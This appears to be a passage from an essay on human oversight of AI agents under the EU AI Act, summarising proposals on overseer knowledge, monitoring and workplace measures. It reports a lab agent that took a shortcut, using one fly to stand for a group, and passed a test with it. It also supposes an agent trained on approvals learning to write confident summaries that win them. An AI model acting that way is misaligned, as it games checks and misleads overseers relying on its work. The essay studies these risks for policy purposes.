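How well this reply works depends on how authorities read "necessary competence". If a certificate and a job title are enough, Green's objection stands. On a stricter reading, the officer must be able to catch the errors that matter. If nobody could catch them even with time and good tools, the employer could not lawfully use the agent, which is close to what Green wants. No authority has had to choose between these readings, because the duty doesn't apply yet. Article 26 doesn't tell employers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, so an employer with a weak overseer could appear to comply for years.

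### Four conditions from a biology laboratory

Two proposals from 2026 would make the developers and employers of agents responsible for much of what individual overseers now have to manage alone. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, argue that effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails
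- observation of what it is doing
- control over what it may do
- timely intervention when something goes wrong.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is little use to an HR officer who can't tell that the ranking has gone wrong. Passi and Singh observe that developers tend to provide buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

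Their examples come from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers noticed the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

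A recruitment agent could take a similar shortcut by ranking people mainly on their last employer. The top candidates might all be good, and an officer who looked only at them would find nothing wrong. But the method would fail when a strong applicant came from an unfamiliar firm.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher could see from a simple graph whether the labels made sense. The HR officer could do an equally quick check, such as looking at the share of applicants with career breaks who reach the shortlist. But neither check catches everything. For example, moving data between two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, and the fly graph would still look plausible.

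These cases show convincingly how a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, but they don't test whether people who have all four components catch more errors. The researchers were also specialists who designed the tasks and examined the agents' work afterwards, whereas the HR officer has to fill a post without known correct answers to check the agent's work against.

### Six groups of measures

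Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi discuss in more detail what developers and employers should do. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the attention and skill that oversight requires. The accounting firm that lost its depreciation skills is consistent with this claim, but experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did no worse after losing their AI than before they had it. The effect is therefore a plausible risk, but it has not been shown to occur generally.

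They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, a tired HR officer who accepts confident summaries teaches the agent to write more of them. They did not run an experiment to test this hypothesis.

Their proposal lists measures in six groups. It includes no tests of them, but experiments on other tasks support some.

| Group | Example for the HR officer | Support from tests |
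|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record an opinion before seeing the agent's score | Indirect: independent double entry caught far more typing errors than checking by eye |
| Decision design | Let software check routine points and save the officer for judgements | Partial: a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant bad rankings and track review times | Good for planted targets, which raised hit rates in laboratory searches; weak for review times |
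| Training and exercises | Practise spotting bad rankings, and rank some applications unaided | Small simulator studies support practice with failures; little evidence for unaided practice |
| Workload and scheduling | Take breaks and rotate between tasks | Breaks kept detection high in a laboratory watch; rotation is uncertain |
| Role design | Don't judge the officer on how fast posts are filled | No direct test; trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect |

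None of these tests involved an HR officer overseeing a ranking agent. Some measures are new ideas, such as tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, but nobody has tested the full combination.

Passi and Singh explain what an overseer needs, and the inventory suggests ways to provide it. Samir Passi co-wrote both proposals, so their agreement is not independent support. Both ask for more than the AI Act does. For example, Passi and Singh want employers to secure access to an agent's records and a right to independent review before adopting the agent.

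Employers may not welcome the best-supported measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, so an AI tool that scored clerks on how well they checked invoices could be high-risk even if the invoice agent was not. An office can avoid that classification by using a spreadsheet, without AI, to count the planted errors each clerk catches.
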